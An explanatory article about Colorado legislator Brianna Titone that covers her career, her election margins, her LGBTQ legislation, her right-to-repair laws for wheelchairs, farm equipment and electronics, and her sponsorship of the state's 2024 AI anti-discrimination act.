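# Brianna Titone: from geology and software to the Colorado House

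## What did Brianna Titone do before politics, and how did she reach the Colorado House?

Brianna Titone is a Democrat from Arvada, a suburb northwest of Denver, who has represented House District 27 in the Colorado House of Representatives since January 2019. Before that she worked as a geologist, a mining consultant and a web developer. She is the first openly transgender person to serve in the Colorado legislature. Her bills include several on the right to repair (requiring manufacturers to supply what owners and independent shops need to fix a product) and a 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In 2026 she ran for state treasurer but did not make the primary ballot. Her fourth and last term ends on January 12, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Brianna Titone*.

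The Colorado House has 65 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 35. Voters approved term limits in 1990, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado House of Representatives District 27*, and a representative may serve up to four consecutive terms. The limit applies to each chamber separately. Someone who has served eight years in the House can still run for any other elected office in the state, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

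Every bill has a prime sponsor, the legislator who introduces it or carries it through one chamber and answers for it there. A bill may have two prime sponsors in each chamber, and other members can add their names as co-sponsors. The bill normally goes to a committee first. The committee can kill it, which the legislature calls postponing it indefinitely, or send it to the whole chamber for debate and then a final vote, called third reading.

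Even senior legislators' bills can fail. The Colorado General Assembly's *Representative Brianna Titone* lists among her 2026 bills one on who owns agricultural data, which the House agriculture committee postponed indefinitely in March. In February, the Finance Committee, of which she was vice chair, had also indefinitely postponed her bill to let local governments tax vacant homes. Another of her bills, on campaign consultants, reached third reading in the House but was voted down there.

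### Training and work

Titone grew up in New York's Hudson Valley and joined a volunteer fire company at 16. She stayed for seven years, until she left for graduate school in 2001, according to her campaign's *Meet Brianna Titone*. By then she had studied physics and geology, with a minor in mathematics, at the State University of New York at New Paltz. The university lists her in the class of 2002, so either she began graduate work before receiving her degree or the campaign has the year slightly wrong.

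She earned a master's degree in geochemistry at Stony Brook University, on Long Island, in 2004. For her thesis she measured the chemical forms, or speciation, of rare-earth elements and thorium in fossils and sediments from the Green River Formation, left by ancient lakes in what are now Wyoming, Utah and Colorado. The same amount of thorium can behave differently depending on which atoms it bonds to. She did part of the work with X-ray beams at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

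According to the Colorado magazine Yellow Scene, Titone then attended a summer program at Western Michigan University in hydrogeology, the study of underground water, which led to environmental consulting. She has described herself as a former hydrogeologist and groundwater modeler, and said in a 2018 Ballotpedia candidate survey that she had worked in eight countries as a geological consultant.

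Geology also took her to Colorado, in about 2008. There she worked as a mining consultant, a substitute teacher at a Jesuit school and a web application developer, according to Colorado Politics' *Brianna Titone’s opponent concedes; Colo.’s first transgender legislator elected*. She also owned a consulting business for a time. Her campaign biography doesn't name employers or give dates for these jobs, so their order is more certain than the years she held them. It does say that she applied to become an FBI special agent but passed the age limit, at 37, before the process ended. She instead helped the police as a volunteer with NecroSearch International, a nonprofit that lends scientific expertise to criminal investigations.

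In 2018, while running for the House, she finished her last degree, a master's in information and communications technology from the University of Denver.

### The 2018 race

Titone's first party posts were local and small. In 2016 she was an alternate delegate for Bernie Sanders at the state level of the caucuses, and she became secretary-treasurer of the Jefferson County Democrats' LGBT caucus. People asked her to run for the House in 2017, and she wrote in 2024 that she had never thought about running before then. She gave Flair a slightly different account in *Brianna Titone*, a profile for the magazine Out Front, saying she knew she was qualified but "figured my identity made it impossible" to win. She changed her mind because Danica Roem, a transgender woman, won a seat in Virginia's legislature in November 2017. Titone declared her candidacy the next month.

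The district had favored Republicans, who won it by 10 points in 2012, 15 in 2014 and 13 in 2016. In June 2018 it had 19,675 active Republican voters, 17,329 Democrats and more than 23,000 voters who belonged to neither party, according to Colorado Politics' *Sias' bid for lieutenant governor moves race for House seat to competitive* (2018). Titone and the Republican incumbent, Lang Sias, were both unopposed in their June 26 primaries. She drew 9,893 votes to his 8,547 and had raised somewhat more money.

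Two weeks later, on July 11, Walker Stapleton, the Republican candidate for governor, picked Sias as his running mate, and Sias gave up his House campaign to run for lieutenant governor. Under party rules, a vacancy committee, a small group of party members from the district, then chose a replacement. Joe Webb, the county's Republican chairman, predicted that his party would hold the seat whoever the committee picked. Vicki Pyne, who worked for a nonprofit that supplies court advocates for vulnerable children, did not enter the race until mid-August, less than three months before the election.

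Titone had been campaigning since the winter. By her count, she and her supporters knocked on at least 30,000 doors (The Colorado Independent, *Brianna Titone, Colorado’s first transgender candidate for state office, declares victory*, 2018). Her platform included better pay for teachers, wider reproductive and civil rights, and a complete move away from fossil fuels. Reporters mostly wanted to talk about her being transgender. She said voters brought it up "once or twice", but she also told a television interviewer that some people had said "mean things" at the door. She gave Pyne credit for not raising the subject.

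The count took most of a week. Pyne led narrowly in the partial totals on election night, November 6. Titone was ahead by nine votes on Wednesday night, 12 on Thursday, and 368 on Friday night. Colorado law requires a recount when the gap is no more than half of one percent of the leader's total, which was about 124 votes in this race. Pyne called to concede on Saturday, while Titone was giving a television interview. Titone won by 439 votes, 24,957 to 24,518.

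Titone told The Colorado Sun (2018) that her campaign had used data to find persuadable voters and had a message that suited people in the middle, "especially those that felt disenfranchised". About fifteen months later, in Colorado Politics' *Q&A with Brianna Titone* (2020), she still mainly credited the campaign's work but said national trends had helped. Democrats won both chambers of the legislature in 2018.

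The returns are consistent with either emphasis. About 49,500 people voted in the race in both 2016 and 2018. The Republican total fell by roughly 2,000 while the Democratic total rose by nearly 4,900. An unaffiliated candidate had taken 6 percent in 2016, but no third candidate ran in 2018. Most of her gain must therefore have come from something other than the drop in Republican votes. She won by 439 votes, so the door-knocking, the national mood, the late change of opponent and the absence of a third candidate could each have been decisive, and vote totals cannot separate their effects.

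### Three re-elections and a new map

Titone won the seat three more times and never had a primary opponent.

| Year | Titone (D) | Republican | Libertarian | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24,957 (50.4%) | Vicki Pyne, 24,518 (49.6%) | none | 439 (0.9 points) |
| 2020 | 29,566 (48.7%) | Vicki Pyne, 27,674 (45.6%) | Cory Schaeffer, 3,468 (5.7%) | 1,892 (3.1 points) |
| 2022 | 26,380 (57.7%) | Lynn Emrick, 18,169 (39.8%) | Jacob Luria, 1,136 (2.5%) | 8,211 (18.0 points) |
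| 2024 | 30,193 (56.8%) | Ed Cox, 22,976 (43.2%) | none | 7,217 (13.6 points) |

The 2020 campaign was rougher. Stephen Humphrey, a Republican colleague in the House, voiced automated calls that described her as "dangerous", and conservative groups sent mailers that misgendered her, according to Westword's *Colorado Treasurer Candidate Brianna Titone Could Make History for Trans Representation (Again)*. She still widened her lead over Pyne, though with a smaller share of the vote. The Libertarian candidate received more votes than the margin between them.

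Westword interprets the later margins as a sign of growing popularity, but they are not enough to show that. Colorado redrew its legislative districts after the 2020 census, effective with the 2022 election. The district in which Titone first ran covered Arvada and slivers of Wheat Ridge and Golden. The new one covers northern Arvada, Golden, Applewood and the mountains of northwestern Jefferson County. The increase from 3 points to 18 therefore compares two different electorates. The Republicans also changed candidates again in 2022. Christina Carlino won their primary unopposed, but Emrick appeared on the November ballot.

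Comparisons between elections held under the same map are more reliable, but there are only two. Titone's margin grew by about two points under the old lines and shrank by more than four under the new ones. Her district was close to even in 2018 and 2020 and fairly comfortable for a Democrat by 2022, but it is hard to say how much of that advantage was due to Titone herself.

### What she was the first to do

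Titone was the first openly transgender member of the Colorado General Assembly and, according to SUNY New Paltz, the fourth openly transgender person in the country to win a state office. Her campaign biography wrongly calls her "Colorado’s first openly transgender elected official". Another openly transgender person had already been elected to office, also in Arvada.

Joanne Conte, who had transitioned in the 1970s and kept it private, won a seat on Arvada's city council in 1991. Political opponents hired an investigator to look into her past, and in 1993, when the newspaper Westword was about to print his findings, she disclosed her transition herself. The Daily Beast's *Before Danica Roem There Was Joanne Conte* describes the coverage that followed and her defeat in 1995. Arvada had an openly transgender elected official for about two years, a quarter of a century before Titone.

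The campaign's claim would fit Conte's story if it meant that Titone was the first person to win an election in Colorado while openly transgender, because Arvada's voters did not know Conte was transgender in 1991. But the campaign did not write that. When announcing a conference, CU Boulder called Titone the first transgender woman to win public office in the state's history, which Conte's election contradicts under any reading.

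The Colorado Independent's headline, which calls Titone the first transgender candidate for state office, is wrong for a different reason. Joanne Conte ran for the Colorado House as an independent in 1994, when everyone knew she was transgender. According to LGBTQ Colorado's *Joanne Conte*, the secretary of state kept her off the ballot, the state supreme court put her back on it by five votes to two, and she lost. Titone talks about Conte on camera in Veteran Documentary Corps' *Field Notes* (2024), and the film's description calls Conte Colorado's first openly trans elected official.

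### Committees and caucus posts

In her first term, Titone served on two House committees, one for health and insurance and one for agriculture and rural affairs, and on the Joint Technology Committee. The technology committee has members from both chambers and oversees the state government's information technology, largely by deciding what to fund. She told Colorado Politics in 2020 that it had authorized funding for a simpler system for reporting sales taxes. It also saw many proposals from public universities that the state could not afford.

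By 2022 she chaired the technology committee and had added Energy and Environment to her seats on Health and Insurance and on Agriculture, Livestock and Water. In her Ballotpedia survey that year, she attributed the technology chair partly to her Denver degree, the energy seat to her background in geology and physics, and the agriculture seat to her work on groundwater. She said she had chosen a second term on the health committee because the subject was complicated and she had already put in the time to learn it.

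Titone has also made a broader claim, telling a reporter in an election year that her scientific education taught her to examine data and to question people who offer only opinion. Her committee record supports a narrower version of this claim, since she served on committees where technical questions come up.

She kept the technology, energy and agriculture posts through her third term. In her fourth, she shifted toward finance as vice chair of the Finance Committee and a member of Appropriations, and she later cited both posts in her campaign for treasurer. Silicon Flatirons' *Representative Brianna Titone*, a profile from a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, lists her as still chairing the technology committee in that term. The Colorado House Democrats' *Brianna Titone* lists her as "Chair/Vice Chair", so she may not have held the chair throughout.

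House Democrats also elected her to their caucus leadership in November 2022. They describe her as the first transgender person in the nation to win such a post in a legislature. Some accounts call her the caucus chair, but her campaign lists the post as "Co-Chair". She has chaired the legislature's LGBTQ+ caucus as well.

### LGBTQ legislation

Titone's most important bill in this field revived a proposed ban on the "panic defense," in which a criminal defendant argues that learning of the victim's sexual orientation or gender identity, or receiving an unwanted advance, provoked the violence. The argument matters in Colorado because a killing in a "sudden heat of passion" carries a lighter penalty than other second-degree murders. In the state's best-known case, Allen Andrade beat Angie Zapata, an 18-year-old transgender woman, to death in Greeley in 2008. Andrade tried the defense, but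 the jury convicted him of first-degree murder and a hate crime. Supporters of a ban pointed out that the defense had worked elsewhere.

One Colorado's *Gay and Trans Panic Defense Ban Introduced in Colorado House* lists the prime sponsors of House Bill 20-1307, the first attempt at a ban in 2020, as Representatives Leslie Herod and Matt Soper and Senators Jack Tate and Jeff Bridges. Titone was not among them, and Bridges later ran against her for treasurer. The House passed the bill 45 to 19 before the pandemic interrupted the session. After legislators came back, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted three to two on May 26 to postpone it indefinitely.

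Titone and Soper then sponsored a new version of the bill in the House, and Tate and Dominick Moreno sponsored it in the Senate, while Herod turned to a bill on police accountability. In a statement in One Colorado's *Gay and Trans Panic Defense Bill Reintroduced*, Titone said she was "stunned" by the committee's vote. The new bill, Senate Bill 20-221, went through both chambers in five days. The Senate passed it 35 to 0 on June 10 and the House passed it 63 to 1 on June 12, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Gay Panic Or Transgender Panic Defense* (2020). The governor signed it on July 13.

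Under the act, evidence about a victim's gender identity or sexual orientation is generally irrelevant in a criminal case, and discovering either one no longer counts as sudden heat of passion. Calling this a ban slightly overstates it, because a party who thinks the evidence is relevant can still ask to use it, though the judge must hold a protective hearing before allowing it.

Two laws on names followed in 2024, and it is easy to credit Titone with the wrong one. People with felony convictions must show a judge "good cause" before they can change their legal names. House Bill 24-1071 counts matching a name to one's gender identity as good cause, though the judge still decides. The case of Tiara Kelley, a transgender woman in Colorado Springs, prompted the bill. She could not change her name because Florida law had turned three misdemeanor charges from past sex work into a felony, as reported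 in News From The States' *Colorado House votes against designating name-change bill ‘Tiara’s Law’*.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) lists Representative Lorena Garcia and Senators Dafna Michaelson Jenet and Kevin Priola as the bill's prime sponsors. Titone voted for it and co-sponsored it. She later made a documentary with Garcia, *Not a Token Bill*, which probably explains some of the confusion.

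Titone carried House Bill 24-1039 with Representative Stephanie Vigil. The bill requires public schools to use a student's preferred name on request, and the governor signed it on April 29, 2024, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Non-Legal Name Changes* (2024).

In the same session, Titone was one of the sponsors of a measure proposing to remove the ban on same-sex marriage from Colorado's constitution. She told Westword that a lobbyist had warned her that Senate Republicans would not support it while her name was on it. She took her name off so that the measure could pass, and it did, with votes from both parties.

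## What did she do for consumers, and how do her right-to-repair laws work?

Titone's main work for consumers is a set of three repair laws, which the legislature passed in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The laws address manufacturers' control over repairs. When a product depends on software, its manufacturer often controls the spare parts, diagnostic programs and manuals, and so controls who can repair it. Danny Katz, who directs the consumer group CoPIRG, told the local television station KOAA that an owner with only one choice of repairer can expect to pay more (*New right to repair law set to empower Colorado consumers*).

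Replacing a broken fan in a computer server, for example, should be simple, but most manufacturers install firmware (the low-level software that lets parts communicate) that stops the server from working with a new fan, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Some powered wheelchairs have a hardware or software lock, and manufacturers did not have to give owners the key, according to *How a Right to Repair Bill Could Speed Up Wheelchair Fixes* in the Denver magazine 5280 (2022).

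Farmers can lose more money waiting for a repair than they pay for the repair itself. Kyler Brown, a Colorado farmer, testified to a Senate committee in 2023 from the cab of a tractor whose lift pump had failed. He had waited two and a half weeks for the repair. He pays about $3,000 a day for labor during harvest, so he considered himself lucky that the pump failed just afterward, according to Fight to Repair's *Ag Equipment Right To Repair Headed To Governor’s Desk in Colorado* (2023).

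### Two failed bills

Titone's first right-to-repair bill covered digital electronics in general. She and Representative Jonathan Singer introduced it as House Bill 20-1195 in January 2020, with Jeff Bridges and John Cooke as prime sponsors in the Senate. On May 27, the House business committee voted 11 to 0 to postpone it indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Digital Repair Bill Of Rights* (2020). The pandemic had interrupted the session, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the idea.

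The next attempt, House Bill 21-1199, got a full hearing. Titone and Representative Steven Woodrow presented it to the same committee on March 25, 2021. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB21-1199* (2021) lists 18 witnesses in favor, nine against and three neutral. The opponents represented heavy-equipment dealers, technology and wireless companies, medical device makers, wheelchair suppliers and video game publishers. One of them was Roy Romer, a former governor who had owned a large John Deere dealership. The committee rejected the bill by 12 votes to one.

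Members said the bill was too broad and left too many questions open, according to Vice (2021). Some worried that an untrained repairer might install a battery badly and start a fire. Others thought the bill would raise the price of phones. Representative Shannon Bird, a Democrat, argued that a manufacturer may set the terms for using its product, and that Apple could hardly have a monopoly on its own product. Woodrow replied that the bill concerned the market for repairs, which is separate from the market for phones, and that more repairers would increase supply and lower prices.

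Wheelchair users gave the most concrete evidence. Kenny Maestas needed a new battery and a repair to his chair's right arm. When he called the company on December 14, it offered him a technician visit on January 18. The company had the parts on file but required an inspection first, and he waited another 28 days after it. Julie Reiskin, who ran a disability rights coalition, answered the fire objection by describing how her own chair had caught fire after authorized technicians installed its batteries improperly. The committee did not ask either of them any questions.

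Monica Duran, a Democrat on the committee, said that she still had "a lot of questions". Titone complained afterwards about a member who cited unanswered questions without having asked any. Three years later, Duran co-sponsored the electronics law.

### Three laws

In 2022 Titone narrowed her right-to-repair effort to powered wheelchairs. She told 5280 that she had not had much success "fighting against all of the largest companies on Earth". David Ortiz, the other prime sponsor in the House, used a powered wheelchair. Donald Clayback, who spoke for suppliers and manufacturers, objected that the chairs are complex and that sending qualified technicians protects the customer. House Bill 22-1031 passed, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on June 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right To Repair Powered Wheelchairs* (2022).

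The law was the first in the nation to cover wheelchair repair. The Pew Charitable Trusts called it the nation's first state right-to-repair law, but Massachusetts already had one for cars.

Titone's next repair bill, House Bill 23-1011, covered farm equipment. She carried it with Ron Weinberg, a Republican. Six weeks before the House vote, the American Farm Bureau Federation had signed an agreement with John Deere that offered farmers paid access to diagnostic tools. Neeley (2023) reported in *Colorado House Advances Repair Bill* that, in return, the federation would encourage state farm bureaus not to support repair legislation. The Rocky Mountain Farmers Union and Colorado's corn, wheat, wool, fruit and cattle associations still backed the bill. Under the act, a manufacturer must comply even if it signs a nationwide memorandum on repair, such as the Deere agreement.

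The House passed the bill 44 to 17 on February 21, 2023, according to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right To Repair Agricultural Equipment* (2023). Accounts of the vote differ, but the 48 to 12 count is from a separate motion that day, marked "PERM", which was probably permission to offer a late amendment.

In 2024 Titone and Woodrow returned to electronics with House Bill 24-1121. Bridges and Nick Hinrichsen sponsored it in the Senate, and the governor signed it on May 28, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024).

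| Bill | Equipment | House vote | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB20-1195 | Digital electronics | none | none | Postponed indefinitely, 11–0 |
| HB21-1199 | Digital electronics | none | none | Postponed indefinitely, 12–1 |
| HB22-1031 | Powered wheelchairs | 44–21 | 30–5 | In force January 1, 2023 |
| HB23-1011 | Farm equipment | 44–17 | 25–8 | In force January 1, 2024 |
| HB24-1121 | Digital electronics | 39–18 | 21–13 | In force January 1, 2026 |

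(The House and Senate votes are those at third reading.)

Titone told Fight to Repair that the wheelchair law had made the farm bill easier to justify. The earlier law had put the wording she needed into the statutes, so in 2023 she was amending a law that people were already using and nobody had challenged in court. She also said legislators had become more open to the idea.

The text of the acts supports her point about wording. The 2023 act added farm equipment to the wheelchair statute, and the 2024 act added electronics to the same set of definitions. The Senate majority shrank each time, though, so the votes don't show growing support. Concessions probably mattered at least as much as precedent, since the 2024 act exempts video game consoles, and game publishers had opposed the 2021 bill. Bridges later called the 2024 act the first repair bill "that Google, Apple, and independent repair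 shops all agreed on", in Colorado House Democrats' *Right to Repair Electronic Equipment Law Goes Into Effect* (2025).

### What the electronics law requires

The law covers hardware that needs digital electronics to work, provided that its first manufacture and its first sale or use in Colorado came on or after July 1, 2021. The manufacturer must offer owners and independent repairers the manuals, parts, tools, firmware and embedded software for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. The full text, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024), sets different price rules for different items:

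- Software tools are free.
- For a tool in physical form, the manufacturer may charge the reasonable cost of preparing and sending it.
- For manuals and firmware, an independent shop gets the best terms that authorized repairers get, after rebates and other discounts, and never pays more than the suggested retail price.
- For parts, the cost must be "fair to both parties", on the terms that authorized repairers get.

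The rule for parts is the loosest, because the act does not define a fair cost or set a maximum price. For wheelchair parts, however, the maximum is the suggested retail price.

The act also restricts parts pairing, in which a manufacturer uses software to identify each component by a unique code. A device can then recognize a replacement and refuse to work properly with it. For equipment first made and sold or used in Colorado after January 1, 2026, a manufacturer may not use pairing to do any of three things:

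- prevent or hinder an owner or independent shop from installing a working replacement part, including one the manufacturer has not approved;
- reduce the device's functions or performance;
- make the device show misleading warnings about unidentified parts, especially ones the owner cannot dismiss at once.

The law still allows some parts pairing, although House Democrats described it as a ban on the practice. A manufacturer may use pairing to record and display a device's repair history. It may also pair a separate biometric part, such as a fingerprint sensor, as long as the sensor is not built into a commonly replaced part like a screen or battery.

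The long list of exemptions includes motor vehicles, boats and aircraft, medical devices other than powered wheelchairs, construction and mining machines, power tools, generators, electric vehicle chargers, alarm systems and game consoles. Routers from an internet provider are exempt if the provider replaces them for free. Manufacturers do not have to release source code or supply anything that would override privacy or anti-theft settings chosen by the owner. They can also protect trade secrets, but they cannot withhold a manual or part needed for a repair by calling it a trade secret.

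A manufacturer that fails to comply commits a deceptive trade practice, which violates the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Section 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2020) lets the attorney general or a district attorney seek up to $20,000 per violation, with each consumer or transaction counted separately.

Consumers and businesses that suffer harm can also sue. Outside class actions, a successful plaintiff recovers the greater of actual damages or $500, plus attorney fees, under *Colorado Revised Statutes* Section 6-1-113. A plaintiff who proves bad faith by clear and convincing evidence recovers the greater of three times actual damages or $500, plus attorney fees.

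### An example: a cracked phone screen

Suppose a customer brings a cracked phone, a model first sold in March 2026, to an independent shop in Denver. Before starting work, the shop must tell the customer in writing that the manufacturer has not authorized the shop and whether it uses parts from other suppliers.

The shop asks the manufacturer for a screen, the repair manual and the program that calibrates the display. The program is free. If authorized repairers buy the manual for $40 and get a $15 rebate, the independent shop should pay no more than $25. The shop gets the screen on the same terms as an authorized repairer, though it and the manufacturer could still argue over whether the price is fair.

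The shop could instead fit a working screen from another company. The phone is allowed to record that the screen is a replacement, but it must not keep the screen from lighting up, dim the picture because of the new part's code, or show a misleading warning. If the shop does the job badly, the manufacturer is not liable.

If the phone model was first made and sold in 2023, the manufacturer must supply the manual, program and screen. However, the manufacturer could still block the other company's screen, because the restrictions on parts pairing do not apply. The law does not cover a model from 2020.

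If the manufacturer refuses to supply anything, the shop might lose $80 in profit. Even if the shop could prove bad faith, triple damages would be only $240, so the $500 minimum would still apply. The right to attorney fees matters more than either figure, because few shops would otherwise hire a lawyer over one screen.

### The 2026 challenge

The electronics law also covers business equipment, such as the servers in data centers. Within weeks of the law taking effect, some legislators tried to narrow it with Senate Bill 26-090, which would have exempted information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would harm national security, the economy or public health.

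The version the Senate passed required the attorney general to review exemptions, considering how buyers would actually use the equipment and whether it was sold through business or government contracts rather than in shops. The Senate passed the bill 22 to 13 on April 16, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026). The Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails* reported that eleven Democrats and two Republicans voted no.

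Cisco, IBM and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill. They accepted repair rights for consumer products but thought the same rules could endanger power grids, sewer systems and military networks. Representative Anthony Hartsook, a Republican sponsor who had worked on infrastructure projects at the Pentagon, said foreign adversaries could use repair information to reverse-engineer a system and break into it. Senator Marc Snyder, a Democratic sponsor, argued that every other state with a comparable law already had such an exemption.

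Titone replied that the companies wanted to protect the "millions and millions of extra money" they earn from repairs, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado’s landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026). That motive may explain why they wanted the exemption, but it does not show that the risk is small.

Billy Rios, a security researcher who once hacked insulin pumps to prove to their manufacturer that they were vulnerable, told the committee that attackers work quickly and remotely and do not take individual machines apart. He said the equipment's owners have to respond to an attack and need repair tools and information to do it fast.

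Opponents also thought the exemption would affect places like stores and schools. Jake Blough, a retired repairman, pointed out that a water department uses the same routers as a department store, and that an elementary school might lose the right to repair a server because a power plant owned the same model. The contract test might not have helped the school, since schools also buy equipment under contracts.

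The security argument has some merit. If hackers could use a fan's repair firmware to control a whole server, the server's owner would be exposed, whoever was at fault. Katz told The Colorado Sun that the manufacturer would be to blame in that case for a bad design, and he may be right. The electronics law had been in force for less than four months, too short a time to tell whether repair materials help attackers more than they help the people restoring a system.

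The House State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs Committee voted seven to four against advancing the bill on April 27. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026) shows that all three Republicans (Scott Bottoms, Brandi Bradley and Stephanie Luck) and four Democrats voted no. The committee then postponed the bill indefinitely.

Polis never had to decide whether to sign the bill. His spokesman said the governor still strongly supported the repair laws, but Polis had also acknowledged that they might need more exemptions, including for critical infrastructure, so a narrower bill could have a better chance.

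### Enforcement so far

There is little evidence yet of how well manufacturers comply. Titone said in 2023 that people had used the wheelchair law effectively, but she gave no figures for repair times or costs. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (September 2026) reported that no state had enforced its repair law. The head of The Repair Association, an advocacy group, told Waste Dive that lawsuits under similar laws were common in other states, so Techdirt's claim may be true only of enforcement by state governments.

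Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with repair technicians, filed the Colorado lawsuits that prompted both reports. In the summer of 2026 it sued Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital camera equipment. Acme alleges that each company failed or refused to provide repair materials. It says it has received hundreds of repair requests for Toast devices and, in Colorado in 2026, at least 25 for Owl Labs equipment and 27 for Blackmagic's. Toast declined to comment, and the other two did not respond to Waste Dive.

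Acme is an awkward champion for consumers. In June 2025 Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, sued the company and its owner in bankruptcy court, alleging that it had defrauded dozens of customers. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers* (2025), Acme charged $25 a day to store devices and collected more than $148,000 in settlements from customers who would have owed about $4,000 in diagnostic fees. The allegations are unrelated to whether Toast withheld parts, but they are a reason to seek independent support for Acme's account.

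A Denver repair shop has also sued the makers of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses over parts, software and technical documents, according to Law360's *Makers Of Meta Glasses Won't Provide Repair Parts, Suit Says*.

The effect of Titone's law on farmers will be hard to separate from that of federal action. Deere settled a monopoly case with the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026 and agreed to open its repair system to farmers and independent technicians, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). The law firm counted 13 states with some kind of repair law by then, and only Colorado had one for farm equipment.

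### Other consumer bills

Titone and Ortiz sponsored a second wheelchair law in 2022, for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for those with low incomes. It removed the need to get approval before repairing powered wheelchairs and other complex mobility devices.

She has also worked on homeowners' associations, the private bodies that collect dues and enforce rules in many housing developments. In 2026 the governor signed her bill on association finances, but her bill on who owns agricultural data failed. That bill was a wider follow-up to the 2023 repair law, which requires manufacturers to share a machine's data for repairs when the owner authorizes it.

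## What was her part in Colorado's law on artificial intelligence?

Titone was a House prime sponsor of the 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, was its chief author and only prime sponsor in the Senate. Titone and Manny Rutinel, the other House prime sponsor, presented the bill together in committee, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). She and Rodriguez spent the next year trying to amend the Act. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a weaker law, which she supported but did not lead.

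### Why she wanted a law

Titone worried that people might not know that unregulated software was judging them, and that the software might be biased. Whether someone gets insurance or loses a job "could be up to an AI algorithm", she said in Connecticut Public's *In writing the country’s most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024). Her example of bias was a system that gives an advantage "if your name is Jared and you played lacrosse."

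Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, shared the first worry. He said companies had used automated systems in employment decisions for at least eight years, and that outsiders knew very little about how. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how common the lacrosse problem is, which was part of the argument for making companies check.

The bill grew out of a similar proposal that had failed in Connecticut earlier in 2024. Titone and Rutinel brought it to a House committee on May 4. Of 17 witnesses, one supported it, four opposed it, one was neutral and 11 wanted amendments. The opponents included both the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. The committee voted seven to four to advance it. On May 8 the House passed it 41 to 22 and the Senate approved the final version 28 to 7, according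 to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### What the 2024 Act would have required

The Act applied to consequential decisions, meaning those with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a Colorado resident's access to certain services and opportunities, or on their cost or terms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists these as education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

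An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making it. To count as a substantial factor, a system had to produce output that assisted the decision and could change the result. A system could therefore fall under the Act even if a loan officer only consulted its score. A separate law enacted the same year, House Bill 24-1147, restricts the use of deepfakes in communications about candidates, according to the law firm Steptoe.

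Developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful different treatment, or an unlawful impact, that disfavors people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's training data, its limitations and how they had tested it. A deployer had to:

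- run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, that analyzed the risk of discrimination;
- notify people before using the system to make a consequential decision about them;
- give anyone who received an adverse decision the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
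- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had discriminated.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to notify people and hear appeals. Consumer Reports (2025) cited this exemption, and the information developers had to supply, as evidence that the Act placed little burden on Colorado businesses.

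Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so people could not sue over a breach, though they kept their rights under other discrimination laws. A violation was a deceptive trade practice, with the same maximum fine as under the repair laws. A company that followed the required procedures was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

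Under the Act, someone fired by an AI process could appeal to the company that had made the decision. The attorney general could take up a complaint but did not have to rule on each one. Titone described a more direct remedy, saying that such a person could "find a resolution through the attorney general's office".

Scherer said unions and civil society groups feared that the Act lacked the "teeth" to change companies' behavior. The New Mexico Legislature's *Colorado’s SB24-205*, a handout on the Act, lists similar criticisms, including that the Act relied heavily on companies to assess and report on themselves and let them withhold information as a trade secret. However, a deployer that withheld information had to tell the consumer and explain on what basis.

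### Second thoughts and a task force

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but wrote that he was concerned about its effect on the technology industry and preferred a national approach. He also objected that the state could use it against companies that discriminated unintentionally, and he asked legislators to refine it before February 2026, when it was due to take effect.

The disagreement about intent was over the law's purpose. A hiring system can favor lacrosse players without anyone planning it, so a law limited to deliberate discrimination would not have covered much of what worried Titone.

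She accepted that the Act was unfinished. She was the House prime sponsor of a companion bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), which created the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Colorado Legislative Council Staff describe the bill as changing the membership and purpose of an older task force on biometric technology and AI.

Rodriguez chaired the new group and Titone was vice chair, according to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025). The other members included Scherer; Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Brittany Morris Saunders, head of the Colorado Technology Association; Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO; and Ron Weinberg, the Republican who had sponsored the farm repair law with Titone.

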